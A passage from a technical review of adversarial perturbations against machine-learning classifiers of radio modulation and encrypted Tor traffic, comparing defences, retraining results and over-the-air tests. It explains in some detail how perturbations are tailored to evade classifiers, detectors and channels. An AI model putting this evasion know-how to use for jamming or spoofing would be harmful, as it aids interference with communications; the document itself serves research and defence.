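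The experiment also appears to use a generator trained on the unsmoothed classifier. A generator adapted to smoothing would train on noisy copies of the inputs and average the gradients over them.

### Three further defences

Other defences withhold labels, remove parts of the signal or prepare the classifier for unfamiliar attacks. Their tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Neural rejection | Sample removal | Meta-learning |
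|---|---|---|---|
| Data | RML2016.10a, SNR 10 dB | RML2016.10a, SNR above 7 dB | trained on RML2016.10a, tested on RML2018.01a |
| Perturbations | universal, iterative method | four input-specific methods | five methods, one of them universal |
| Strength | a range of PNRs, including 0 dB | $\varepsilon$ from 0.025 to 0.1 for three of the methods | not reported |
| Recomputed against the defence | yes | no | no |
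| Cost on clean signals | 10% of correct labels withheld | about 3% of signals treated as perturbed | not reported |

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* replaces the output layer of VT-CNN2 with a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each input with stored training examples. If $\xi$ is the list of features that the network computes from a signal, the score for a class is

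$$S(\xi) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|\xi - \xi_i\|^2} + b$$

Here $\xi_i$ are the features of the stored examples, $\alpha_i$ their weights, and $y_i$ is 1 for examples of the class and −1 for all others. Every term shrinks as the input moves away from the stored examples, so an input unlike any of them scores low for all classes. The system withholds the label if the highest score is below a threshold. VT-CNN2's outputs always add up to 1, so one can be high even for an input that resembles nothing in the training set.

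The researchers adapted the iterative universal attack to this defence. They computed gradients through both the network and the support vector machine, and counted a perturbation as successful only if the label was wrong and its score was above the threshold. They computed ten vectors, each from 50 randomly chosen signals, and averaged the results over 5,490 test signals. At a PNR of 0 dB, the defended system was almost 20% more accurate than the undefended network.

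The paper does not state how this accuracy counts rejected signals. A rejection counts as a failure for the attack, which suggests that a rejected perturbed signal counts as a success for the operator. In that case, part of the gain comes from signals that received no label. Rejecting them is useful if wrong labels are dangerous, but a party that only wants to hide a modulation scheme still succeeds. The threshold also rejects 10% of the clean signals that the system would have labelled correctly, which lowers accuracy on clean signals by about 7 percentage points for a classifier that is right about 70% of the time.

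The attack may also have been too weak. Sadeghi and Larsson found that, with 50 samples, their principal-component method harmed VT-CNN2 more than the iterative method did. A tester could run the principal-component method on the defended system with the same gradients, then train a generator on that system.

### Removing the most harmful samples

Dong and colleagues use Shapley values, a measure from game theory, to find the parts of a perturbed signal that mislead the classifier. The Shapley value of an input feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature is added to a subset $S$ of the others:

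$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $f$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose there are only two features, and the probability is 0.1 with neither, 0.6 with the first alone, 0.2 with the second alone and 0.4 with both. Adding the first feature raises the probability by 0.5 if the second is absent and by 0.2 if it is present, so the first feature's value is the average, 0.35. Adding the second raises the probability by 0.1 if the first is absent and lowers it by 0.2 if the first is present, so the second feature's value is −0.05. The second feature lowers the probability on average, and removing it raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.6. A window of 256 values has far too many subsets for an exact calculation, so Dong and colleagues approximate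 the feature values with gradients.

The defence has three stages:

1. A detection network decides whether a signal is perturbed. Signals that appear clean go to the ordinary classifier.
2. The operator computes Shapley values for 330 perturbed signals with known labels, averages them by position in the window, and removes the positions with the most negative averages from all perturbed signals.
3. It retrains the classifier on 2,000 perturbed signals with the same positions removed.

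The detector recognised about 97% of clean signals, so if the rest of the system works as described, the defence lowers accuracy on clean signals by at most about 3 points. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the defence raised accuracy on perturbed signals by about 25%, 51% and 34% for three gradient-based methods. The gains were smaller for weaker perturbations. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the 51% gain fell to 15%. Retraining without removing any positions gave clearly worse results, so the second stage contributes. With 40 labelled signals instead of 330, accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ was 8.69% lower.

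These strengths are hard to compare with those in other work because Dong and colleagues give neither a PSR nor the factor by which they scaled the signals. They must have scaled them up, since a change of 0.025 would otherwise be larger than the signals in RML2016.10a.

They also generate all perturbed signals before applying the defence. An attacker who knows which positions the operator removes can put the perturbation's power in other positions, and one who knows the detector can optimize the perturbation to evade it.

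The four methods did not include a universal perturbation. A fixed vector would suit this defence in one respect, because the labelled signals and the later ones would contain the same perturbation. But an unsynchronised attacker would shift the vector by a different amount in each window, so the harmful positions would move. The operator also needs labelled signals recorded during the current attack, which require the same cooperation from a transmitter as pilots do.

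### Preparing for unseen attacks and channels

A classifier in service faces new channels as well as new perturbations, and *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* tests both together. Its first phase uses meta-learning, which looks for weights that a few further training steps can adapt to a new task. Each task combines one attack method with one surrogate model. The operator trains a temporary copy of the classifier on half of a task's perturbed signals:

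$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{first half}}(\theta)$$

It then measures the copy's loss on the other half and adjusts the original weights to lower that loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{second half}}(\theta')$$

The second phase takes place after deployment and uses 5 or 10 labelled signals per modulation scheme, along with many unlabelled ones. An additional network learns to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal comes from the old or the new environment. The classifier learns features that make this impossible, so that what it learned in the old environment still applies in the new one.

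The researchers trained on RML2016.10a and tested on RML2018.01a, which has more difficult channels, using the seven modulation schemes common to both. The table shows error rates under perturbation, and the last two columns use 10 labelled signals per scheme.

| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Ordinary fine-tuning | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
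| Clean signals | 79.6% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning | 53.6% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

The first figure is exactly the error rate of random guessing among seven classes. Meta-learning has the lowest error in every column, but even the full method mislabels almost two signals in five. Domain adaptation also lowered the error of the network trained only on clean signals, from 79.6% to 56.1%. This is below the 66.0% for adversarial training without adaptation, so much of the error probably comes from the change of data set. The paper reports neither the strength of the perturbations nor the accuracy on clean signals, so a reader cannot tell how much of the error comes from the perturbations and how much from the change of data set.

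The classifier had already trained on every attack method used in the "unseen" attacks. Five attack methods and 11 surrogate architectures make 55 combinations, of which 50 were used for training and the other five for testing. Each method occurs in 11 combinations, so at least six of them must have been in the training set. One of the five methods is Sadeghi and Larsson's principal-component attack, but the paper gives no separate result for it.

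All the perturbations were computed on surrogate models, not the defended classifier, so the results apply to an attacker who knows neither the operator's network nor its defence. A stricter test would exclude all 11 combinations of one attack method from training and then compute that attack on the adapted classifier.

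## How traffic classifiers are defended

An operator that fingerprints websites or correlates flows can record traffic and classify it later. A relay cannot change packets it has already forwarded, so the operator can study how the relay perturbs traffic, retrain the classifier on examples of the perturbed traffic, and then classify the recordings. How well a universal perturbation protects a relay's users therefore depends largely on whether retraining works, but the first published tests mostly covered defences taken from image recognition.

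### Three defences from image recognition

Nasr and colleagues adapted three methods to packet features.

Madry-style adversarial training, named after the researcher whose group proposed it, looks for a harmful change to each training example $x$ by repeating the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

This moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ keeps the result within a fixed distance of $x$. The network trains on the result with the correct label. Packet directions can only be +1 or −1, so Nasr and colleagues instead flipped the directions of randomly chosen packets.

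Input-gradient regularisation trains the network to have small gradients, so that small changes to the input have little effect. It minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

Nasr and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10.

Like randomised smoothing, region-based classification takes a vote over altered copies of the input, but it does not change how the classifier is trained. It makes each copy by flipping the directions of 125 randomly chosen packets. Flipping more would have lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic.

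All three methods assume that a perturbed input differs from the original by small, independent changes to single values. A relay instead inserts packets, each of which shifts all the later ones. If one packet in ten differs in direction from the packet before it, a single dummy packet near the start of a 5,000-packet trace changes about 500 values. Region-based classification uses only copies of the received trace with 125 values flipped, so the original trace is about four times as far from the received one as any copy is.

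The same insertion is also too large a step for gradient regularisation. Changing 500 values by 2 each gives a vector of length $\sqrt{2000}$, or about 45, while the whole trace has length $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 71. A small gradient says little about the loss after a step of that size. (Convolutional filters tolerate shifts to some extent, so many insertions that look large by this measure still do no harm.)

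The adapted version of Madry's method is much weaker than the original because it makes random flips, whereas the original uses gradients to search for a damaging change. A closer adaptation would insert packets at the positions that raise the loss most. Even training on packets inserted at random positions would be a useful baseline, since it would show how much a classifier gains from exposure to shifts alone.

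### Training on generated perturbations

Nasr and colleagues then designed a defence specifically for this attack. The operator knows the perturbing party's objective and its parameters, but not whether the perturbation targets a particular site or label. The operator trains the classifier for one epoch (one pass through the data), then trains perturbation generators against it for every combination of source and target. The perturbed traces are added to the training set with their correct labels.

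Like the radio version, the published pseudocode mistakenly adds these traces only after the last epoch. But the defended classifier must have been trained on some of them, since it did better than the undefended one.

The table gives the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting and the share of true pairs that DeepCorr recognises at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. Without a perturbation, these are 92% and 79% respectively. The delays have a mean of zero and the standard deviation shown.

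| Perturbation | No defence | Madry-style | Gradient regularisation | Region-based | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting, 20 packets | 60% | 84% | 62% | 54% | 84% |
| Deep Fingerprinting, 100 packets | 28% | 48% | 23% | 23% | 60% |
| Deep Fingerprinting, 500 packets | 8% | 19% | 2% | 7% | 24% |
| DeepCorr, 10 ms | 63% | 70% | 62% | 63% | 74% |
| DeepCorr, 50 ms | 21% | 25% | 23% | 22% | 32% |
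| DeepCorr, 100 ms | 13% | 18% | 13% | 14% | 23% |

The tailored defence is the best or joint best in every row, but it recovers only about a fifth of the loss against strong perturbations. It regains 16 of the 84 percentage points lost with 500 packets, and 11 of the 58 lost with 50 ms delays. Deep Fingerprinting often does worse with gradient regularisation or region-based classification than with no defence.

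The gains against weak perturbations are uncertain because the undefended scores conflict with the main results, which imply an undefended accuracy of about 50% with 100 packets. If that baseline is correct, Madry-style training did not improve accuracy, and the tailored defence improved it by 10 points instead of 32.

The DeepCorr rows also show that the shift is not the only reason the borrowed defences fail. Delays change the gaps between packets without moving any packet to another position, much as noise changes the pixels of an image. At 50 ms, the three borrowed defences still gained only 1 to 4 points. The harmful patterns a trained generator finds are probably rare in random samples.

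Nasr and colleagues say that their defence lengthens training by orders of magnitude and does not scale to larger models. The slowdown comes from the number of source and target combinations. The source can be any site or one particular site, and the target can be any wrong label or one particular label, which gives about 9,100 combinations for 95 websites. If the generator for each combination took the five hours reported for a full training run, a single round would take more than five years on one graphics processor. They must have used shorter runs or fewer combinations, but they do not say which.

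They also do not report the retrained classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed traffic. An operator would need this figure before adopting the defence, since most connections may not pass through a perturbing relay.

### Can the operator simply retrain?

The 8% accuracy with 500 inserted packets was measured on a classifier that had not been trained on perturbed traffic. A real operator can visit websites through the same relay, record the shaped traces and train on them, so a test against a fixed classifier overstates the protection. Rahman and colleagues had tried an input-specific perturbation before Mockingbird, but retraining defeated it.

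Nasr and colleagues reply that an operator can learn one perturbation, or a few, but not the output of a generator that produces a new one for every trigger. To test this, they generated 5,000 perturbations for each application, the most their memory allowed. For DeepCorr, they plotted the $\ell_2$ distances between perturbations and found that the perturbations differed from one another but had similar effects on the classifier.

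The distances are weak evidence that the perturbations are hard to learn. Two unrelated timing perturbations with $n$ gaps and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ are about $\sigma\sqrt{2n}$ apart, which is 490 ms when $n = 300$ and $\sigma = 20$ ms. But if a generator could produce only ten unrelated patterns, nine out of ten pairs of its outputs would still be that far apart, and an operator could easily learn ten patterns. The training objective for traffic also has no term that rewards variety, unlike the one Bahramali and colleagues later used for radio.

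For inserted packets, a more direct check is to generate a few thousand perturbations and count how often each position receives a dummy packet. If the same few hundred positions appear almost every time, the generator in effect has a single perturbation. This can happen because the generator's last layer turns 500 hidden values into 5,000 outputs by a linear map plus a constant. If the constant dominates, the largest outputs occur at nearly the same positions whatever the trigger.

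Even truly varied perturbations would not guarantee that the classifier fails. The operator can train a network on examples to recognize a website by features that survive most perturbations, without having to identify the perturbation itself.

### An independent test on Tor traffic

In *SoK*, a systematic re-evaluation of nine traffic-shaping schemes, Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023) tested this directly. They recorded 19,000 visits to 95 websites, with ten pages per site, and trained Var-CNN on the unshaped traces. They used the method of Nasr and colleagues to train a generator against Var-CNN and confirmed that its perturbations were highly effective. Finally, they trained a new classifier on traces perturbed by the same generator.

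The new classifier was 89.6% accurate on perturbed traffic, compared with 95.1% on unshaped traffic, so after retraining the perturbation reduced accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. With the Tor Browser's strictest security setting, which blocks most dynamic content, the difference was about 2 points. The generator had varied its perturbations throughout, but this did not prevent the classifier from learning to classify the perturbed traffic.

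Mathews and colleagues also estimated how much information about the website remained in the perturbed traffic. Identifying one of 95 equally likely sites takes 6.57 bits. Hand-designed features, such as packet counts and burst sizes, still carried 6.56 bits, almost the same as without the perturbation. The features that the neural network had learned carried only an estimated 5.74 bits. This supports the view that the perturbation mainly exploits weaknesses of one trained classifier and hides little information about the site.

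Other schemes also lost most of their reported protection when the operator trained on shaped traffic:

| Scheme | Accuracy in the scheme's own paper | Accuracy after retraining | Added bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | – | 95.1% | – |
| Universal perturbations | 1–16% | 89.6% | 20% |
| DFD | below 15% | 94.2% | 54% |
| BiMorphing | 19% | 81.0% | 61% |
| TrafficSliver | below 16% | 5.4% | 0% |

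The original papers used other data and classifiers, so only large differences between the two accuracy columns are meaningful. DFD lengthens each burst of packets by a random percentage. Its designers trained the classifier on bursts lengthened by a fixed percentage and tested it on variable ones, and this mismatch explains much of their result. BiMorphing pads bursts to resemble those of another site, and its designers did not test it against deep networks.

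TrafficSliver remained effective because it splits a visit over several paths, so an observer on one path never receives most of the packets. The defence does not work against an observer who sees all the paths. On an older data set with simulated splitting, the retrained classifier also reached 41%.

The universal perturbations also had high overhead. With the settings their designers suggest, they increased the duration of a trace by 411%, so a 10-second visit would take about 51 seconds. Some of the increase is padding after the page has loaded, but much of it comes from delays to real packets, which fits the earlier calculation that small delays add up over a connection. The 20% bandwidth figure is for the data set as a whole. The average increase per visit was 370%, presumably because a fixed number of dummy packets is a large proportional increase for short pages.

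### Who moves last

Accuracy was 89.6% after retraining, compared with 24% for the tailored defence with 500 packets. The data, the strength of the perturbations and the training all differ, but which side adapted last may matter most. Mathews and colleagues fixed the generator before they trained the new classifier, so the operator adapted last. If Nasr and colleagues trained a new generator against each defended classifier, the relay adapted last. They do not describe the procedure, but they remark that all defences do poorly against strong perturbations because the other side knows exactly how the defence works, which fits this reading.

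An operator that stores traffic can always respond last by retraining its classifier on the recordings. Even if a relay changed its generator every week, the operator could later train on each week's traffic. In radio tests, the attack comes last, because the tester recomputes the perturbation against the finished defence. A report on a traffic classifier should give two results, one with a generator trained on the final classifier and one with a classifier trained on the final generator's output.

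Mathews and colleagues assume that the operator has the relay's generator or a similar one. They argue that the generator must be public for many Tor users to use it. A private relay could keep its generator secret, and the operator would then have to collect real visits through the relay or train its own generator. In the radio experiments, a separately trained generator did not protect the autoencoder link, which suggests that it may be a poor substitute. Recording visits is slower than simulating them, but it gives the operator the perturbations that the relay actually uses.

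There appears to be no independent test of the tailored defence, or of universal perturbations against DeepCorr, so it is unknown whether retraining would restore flow correlation as it restored website fingerprinting. Full recovery seems unlikely when delays are strong, because random jitter removes some timing information that no classifier can recover.

*Adversarial Network Traffic* (2020) provides independent evidence that deep traffic classifiers are vulnerable. It reports large drops in performance when small universal perturbations are injected into single packets, the contents of flows or the time series of flows. But it uses its own attacks, so it does not check the figures of Nasr and colleagues.

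### Training on traffic that could exist

Some traffic classifiers must classify a connection while it is still open, which gives an adversary a better chance to adapt. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) studies three such tasks: detecting VPN traffic, recognising which mobile app a connection belongs to, and inferring the quality of a video call. Their system, PANTS, generates perturbed traffic for the operator to train the classifier on.

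Many of these classifiers use summary features, such as the shortest and longest gap between packets. An attack method from image recognition changes each feature separately, so it may make the shortest gap longer than the longest, which is impossible in real traffic. Other changes are possible but make the traffic useless. For example, delaying the packets of an internet call until it looks like web browsing might mislead the classifier, but it would also make conversation impossible.

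PANTS combines an ordinary adversarial search with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The search finds feature values that would mislead the classifier. The solver then looks for a packet sequence that has the most important of these values, stays within the perturbing party's limits and keeps the connection usable. The operator adds the resulting sequences to the training data with their correct labels, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process on the new one.

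In the app-recognition tests, replacing the training examples with image-style adversarial ones made classifiers more robust but less accurate, while adding such examples to the ordinary data did not improve robustness. Classifiers did become more robust when the added examples were valid packet sequences found by an adversarial search. Adding synthetic traffic generated without that search hardly helped, so the benefit did not come just from having more data.

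Jin and Apostolaki then attacked the retrained classifiers again with three methods: PANTS, the universal method of Nasr and colleagues, and Amoeba, which uses reinforcement learning and needs only the classifier's outputs. The table shows the average improvement in robustness, apparently measured as the relative fall in each attack's success rate.

| Classifier retrained on | Attacked by PANTS | Attacked by Amoeba | Attacked by the universal method |
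|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS examples | 58% | 50% | 51% |
| Amoeba examples | 21% | 37% | 8% |

Training on valid sequences roughly halved the universal method's success, even though the operator had not trained on universal perturbations. Training on Amoeba's examples helped mainly against Amoeba. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba keeps exploiting the same weakness, so the classifier learns less from its examples.

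On the original classifiers, the universal method had a median success rate of 10%, against 35% for PANTS. This is not a fair measure of how well the universal method works on Tor. PANTS sees each connection before perturbing it. The universal method does not, so it cannot take into account limits on the connection as a whole, and the test counts a perturbation that breaks one as a failure. The test also allowed at most 20 inserted packets and delays of up to 20% of the connection's duration, so it is weak evidence of how the method performs with 500 insertions.

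After retraining, the lowest accuracy on ordinary traffic fell from 76.7% to 74.0% among Jin and Apostolaki's app classifiers and from 89.0% to 86.0% among their VPN classifiers, although they state that accuracy on such traffic does not drop. The attacks still succeed on some connections, and Jin and Apostolaki do not claim protection against methods they did not try.

### Certified robustness

A certificate would fill that last gap by proving that no change within stated limits can alter the label. Certificates from image recognition cover small changes to each value, which again excludes inserted packets. Jin and Apostolaki make a similar criticism of BARS, an earlier scheme that certifies traffic classifiers against changes to features. They note that a single dummy packet sent after a short delay can move the features outside the certified region.

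In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose certification that works with different classifier architectures and traffic representations. The threats it addresses include padding, delays and inserted dummy packets. An operator should compare the certified limits with the perturbations it expects, because a guarantee against five inserted packets, though correct, would be of little use against a relay that inserts 500.

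"Robust" can also describe a classifier that does well on the hardest samples of ordinary traffic. *PERO* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains large encrypted-traffic models to do better on the samples with the highest loss, for example the worst 10%. A small network predicts which samples these are, so the large model can concentrate on them with less computation. All the samples come from existing traffic, whereas a universal perturbation creates inputs that may not resemble any of them. A high score on the worst 10% is therefore not evidence that a classifier withstands perturbation.

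## From simulation to real channels and real networks

In nearly all the radio experiments described so far, software added the perturbation to stored samples. A real perturbation leaves the attacker's antenna, crosses its own channel and passes through the receiver's filters before it reaches the classifier. Traffic experiments have a similar gap when they change the numbers a classifier reads rather than the packets of a live connection.

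### What a radio channel does to a perturbation

When a signal $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$ come from different transmitters, the receiver gets

$$r = h_t * x + h_a * \delta + n$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_a$ describe the two channels, $n$ is noise, and the star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and rescaled copies of a signal. RML2016.10a includes a version of $h_t$, but most tests leave out $h_a$ or reduce it to a random phase.

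Distance determines how strong the perturbation is on arrival. If the two transmitters have powers $P_a$ and $P_t$ in decibels and stand at distances $d_a$ and $d_t$ from the receiver, the received PSR is roughly

$$\mathrm{PSR} = P_a - P_t + 10\,\gamma \log_{10}(d_t/d_a)$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is 2 in free space and about 2.7 in a city. With equal powers and $\gamma = 2.7$, a PSR of −10 dB means the perturbing transmitter is 2.3 times as far away as the ordinary one. At ten times the ordinary transmitter's distance, the PSR is −27 dB, and the perturbing transmitter would need 50 times the power to get back to −10 dB. Setting a PSR in a simulation therefore also means assuming how far away the perturbing transmitter is.

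Reflections make the received power vary around this average. In Rayleigh fading, the usual model when no direct path exists, the power is at least 10 dB below its average about 9.5% of the time. Reflections that arrive late also change the perturbation's shape. If an equally strong echo travels 300 metres further, it arrives one microsecond later, which is one sample in the radio data set. The perturbation's lowest-frequency components then double in amplitude, while those at half the sample rate cancel. A single echo can therefore greatly strengthen or weaken a perturbation that consists of only a few frequencies.

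Frequency offset is easier to overlook. If the perturbing transmitter's oscillator is off by one part in a million at 2.4 GHz, the phase of the perturbation turns by about 111 degrees within a window of 128 samples. A perturbation of constant amplitude then keeps 73% of its power in the original pattern. At ten parts in a million, the phase turns through about three full circles and less than 0.1% of the power remains in that pattern. Bahramali and colleagues rotate the whole window by one angle during training, which does not cover this drift. Movement matters much less, because a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second turns the phase by at most 11 degrees per window.

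### Perturbations designed for a channel

In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated a separate channel for the perturbation, with path loss, Rayleigh fading and shadowing (the effect of obstacles). They attacked VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB. Perturbations computed without accounting for the channel hardly lowered the classifier's accuracy at low PNR, even though the attacker knew the exact input.

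To take the channel into account, let $H$ be a diagonal matrix with the channel's gain for each sample, and $g$ the gradient of the loss. The perturbation arrives as $H\delta$, so the choice that raises the loss fastest for a given transmitted power is

$$\delta \propto H^{*} g$$

where the star now denotes the complex conjugate. This puts the power where the channel is good. The more obvious method divides by the gains, so that the intended pattern arrives undistorted, but it spends most of its power on the samples that the channel weakens most.

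Suppose the intended perturbation has two equal values, and the channel passes the first unchanged but reduces the second to a tenth. With a total power of 1, dividing by the gains means sending 0.10 and 0.995, and both arrive as 0.10. The conjugate method sends 0.995 and 0.10, which arrive as 0.995 and 0.01. This distorts the pattern but moves the input five times as far in the intended direction as dividing by the gains does. The conjugate method also did more harm in the simulations.

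Kim and colleagues then removed the perturbing party's knowledge step by step. The version that knows neither the input nor the current channel, only the channel's distribution, works as follows:

1. Draw a random channel for each signal in a collected sample.
2. Compute the best perturbation for each pair of signal and channel.
3. Combine these perturbations with Sadeghi and Larsson's principal-component method.

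They also tried a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses perturbations into a few numbers. It averaged the compressed forms of 40 perturbations and expanded the result into a universal one. When the perturbing party knew the channel exactly, this universal perturbation did more harm than one made for a known input and divided by the channel gains. When the party knew only the channel's distribution, the autoencoder's perturbation did about as well as the one from the principal component.

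Surrogates were less reliable here than in the earlier radio tests. Perturbations computed on a surrogate with the target's architecture worked about as well as those computed on the target itself, but those computed on a surrogate with an extra hidden layer did no better at high PNR than perturbations that ignored the channel.

A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. A perturbation designed for both receivers fooled both, but designing it required knowing both channels. An operator could take advantage of differences between channels by placing several receivers apart and comparing their labels. The attacker also has to learn the channel, usually by listening to the receiver's own transmissions on the same frequency, which doesn't work if the receiver never transmits.

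However, the simulated channel was probably harsher than a real one. If the gain were the same for all samples in a window, dividing by it and multiplying by its conjugate would give the same perturbation after scaling. The two methods gave different results, so the gain must have varied within the window. The window lasts only 128 microseconds, and real channels change very little in that time. If the gains had independent random phases, on average only 1/128 of the received power would stay in the intended pattern. With a single gain for the whole window, all the power would stay in that pattern, apart from a rotation common to all samples. Perturbations that ignore the channel may therefore work better in practice than in this study, at least where echoes are weak, and a second receiver may be less safe.

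The path-loss formula, as printed, also applies the exponent of 2.7 to amplitude, although such exponents normally describe power. At the simulated distance, this gives a loss of 54 dB instead of the usual 27 dB. The paper does not specify whether the PNR refers to transmitted or received power, so the results cannot be converted into distances. All the experiments also assume that the perturbation arrives synchronised with the signal.

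### Perturbations that fit the signal's band

A receiver filters out frequencies outside its band, which removes much of the energy of an ordinary perturbation. In *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that more than 44% of the energy of each of three standard types of perturbation, one of them universal, was outside the signal's band in simulated transmissions. An ideal filter would therefore weaken each type by at least 2.5 dB. An operator can also look for this energy, since ordinary signals have almost none at those frequencies.

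Their own method trains a generator that receives random numbers and a modulation scheme. It converts the generator's output into frequencies and sets those outside the band to zero, which leaves 31 of 128. It then converts the result back, limits its amplitude, adds it to a signal and passes both through a simulated channel to the classifier. Training lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct scheme. About 8% of the perturbation's energy was still out of band, probably because limiting the amplitude puts some back there. Filtering it out would lower the perturbation's power by less than 0.4 dB.

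These perturbations are class-universal, so each works on any signal of one modulation scheme. The intended user is a transmitter that hides its own scheme from an eavesdropper, so it already knows which perturbation to use, whereas a jammer would have to recognise the scheme first. The transmitter also adds the perturbation before transmission, so signal and perturbation cross the same channel with the same delay, phase and frequency offset. "Channel-robust" is therefore a much weaker claim here than it would be for a perturbation sent from a separate transmitter.

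The channel was also mild. The steady part of the received signal had ten times the power of the fluctuating part, and the frequency shift was at most 2 Hz. Still, the channel overwhelmed the perturbations at an SNR below about −8 dB. Above that level, the new method did more harm than a standard universal perturbation but less than input-specific ones. Input-specific perturbations also had a large advantage without a channel. On RML2016.10a, with ten iterations each, a standard universal perturbation reduced the accuracy of Zhang, Fu and colleagues' classifier to 42.6%, and an input-specific method reduced it to 20.4%.

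Two of the paper's formulas need correcting before the method is reimplemented. The printed amplitude limit sets all negative values to zero and leaves positive ones uncapped. In the version for known inputs, the printed update would raise the classifier's confidence in the correct label. None of the experiments used a real channel, because RML2016.10a is a simulated data set, although the paper describes it as collected from real signals.

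*Dual-Domain Constraints* includes an explicit Fourier-based filter in its experiments on perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB. The study does not call its perturbations universal, but such a filter would be useful in any simulated test.

### Measurements over the air

Two studies with real radios appear to reach opposite conclusions. The first, *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022), used a testbed with 64 antennas hanging from the ceiling of an office of about 210 square metres. Five radios of the same model, the USRP N210, sent identical Wi-Fi signals, and a neural network learned to tell them apart by their hardware imperfections with 59% accuracy. The study then tested whether five other radios could pass for the first five. They succeeded 20% of the time when they sent their own signals, which is chance level for five classes, and 30% of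 the time when they replayed recordings of the radios they were imitating.

The 30% success rate came from replaying signals, and no radio added anything to another's signal, so it is not a result about universal perturbations. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the low rate to the channel, but the hardware could also explain it. A replayed signal has passed through the eavesdropper's receiver and the imitator's transmitter, and both add the kind of imperfections the classifier looks for. Because the classifier's accuracy is limited, even a perfect copy would succeed only about 59% of the time. Chance is about 20%, so replaying gained 10 of the 39 percentage points available above it.

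On the same testbed, the learned filter FIRNet succeeded 79% of the time. With 20 coefficients and a looser limit on their size, it reached 97%. A method that had learned from the classifier's responses could therefore work over a real channel. But FIRNet changes the sender's own signal, so this result does not cover universal perturbations either. Restuccia and colleagues tested their universal jamming waveform only in simulation, and they do not report the distances or transmit powers used on the testbed.

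The second study, *Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023; presented at a security conference in 2025), did send universal perturbations over the air. It attacks links in which neural networks encode images and other media directly as radio signals. The attacker knows neither the receiver's model nor which kind of medium the signal carries. The researchers built a real-time platform from software-defined radios and report that the attack withstood adversarial training and subtraction of the perturbation, which fits the results of Bahramali and colleagues.

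Chang and colleagues published results with their code that measure the quality of the received images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the squared error in the pixels grows. The perturbation lowered the ratio from 33.30 dB to 25.81 dB, a 5.6-fold increase in squared error. Structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.927 to 0.724. These figures lack a baseline of random noise at equal power.

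The two studies are consistent. An attacker imitating a particular radio has to reproduce its imperfections, and most distortions during transmission make the copy worse. An attacker who only wants to spoil an image can succeed with many different distortions, including some that the channel introduces.

A third study used real signals but did not transmit the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* recorded ten commercial devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. Its universal perturbation caused errors on 81.7% of packets when the surrogate model and devices differed from the target's and there was a delay between recording and attack. But the researchers added the perturbation in software, after the receiver had synchronised and normalised the signal and corrected its frequency. They describe this as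 the worst case for the operator. A transmitted perturbation would pass through those steps with the signal. Normalisation, for example, would divide both by their combined strength.

| | Replay | FIRNet | *Magmaw* | LoRa study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | USRP N210 radios | USRP N210 radios | software-defined radios | ten LoRa devices, USRP N210 receiver |
| Target | identifies five radios | identifies five radios | neural image link | identifies ten devices |
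| Sent over the air | recordings of other radios | the sender's own signal, filtered | a universal perturbation | only the unperturbed signals |
| Aim | imitation | imitation | damage to the image | any wrong label |
| Result | 30% success | 79–97% success | image quality down 7.5 dB | 81.7% wrong labels |

There appears to be no over-the-air test from 2026 of a universal perturbation against a modulation classifier. Because radio channels are linear, a tester can approximate one without a synchronised test site. They send the signal and the perturbation at separate times, each from its own position, and add the two recordings in software with random delays. The sum contains the receiver's noise twice, so both recordings should be strong relative to that noise, and the tester can add more afterwards to reach the intended SNR. This method misses the effects of automatic gain control and overloaded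 amplifiers, which respond to both signals at once.

### Changing features and changing packets

A relay has an advantage over a jammer because encrypted packets arrive exactly as the relay sent them. But it can make only changes that are possible on real packets. Suppose a connection has three packets of 100, 200 and 600 bytes, and a classifier uses the smallest size, 100, and the mean, 300. An attack on these features might raise the smallest size to 300 and keep the mean at 300. All three packets would then have to be 300 bytes, so the relay would have to shrink the largest. If it can only pad, it has to enlarge the first two packets to 300 bytes, which raises the mean to 400.

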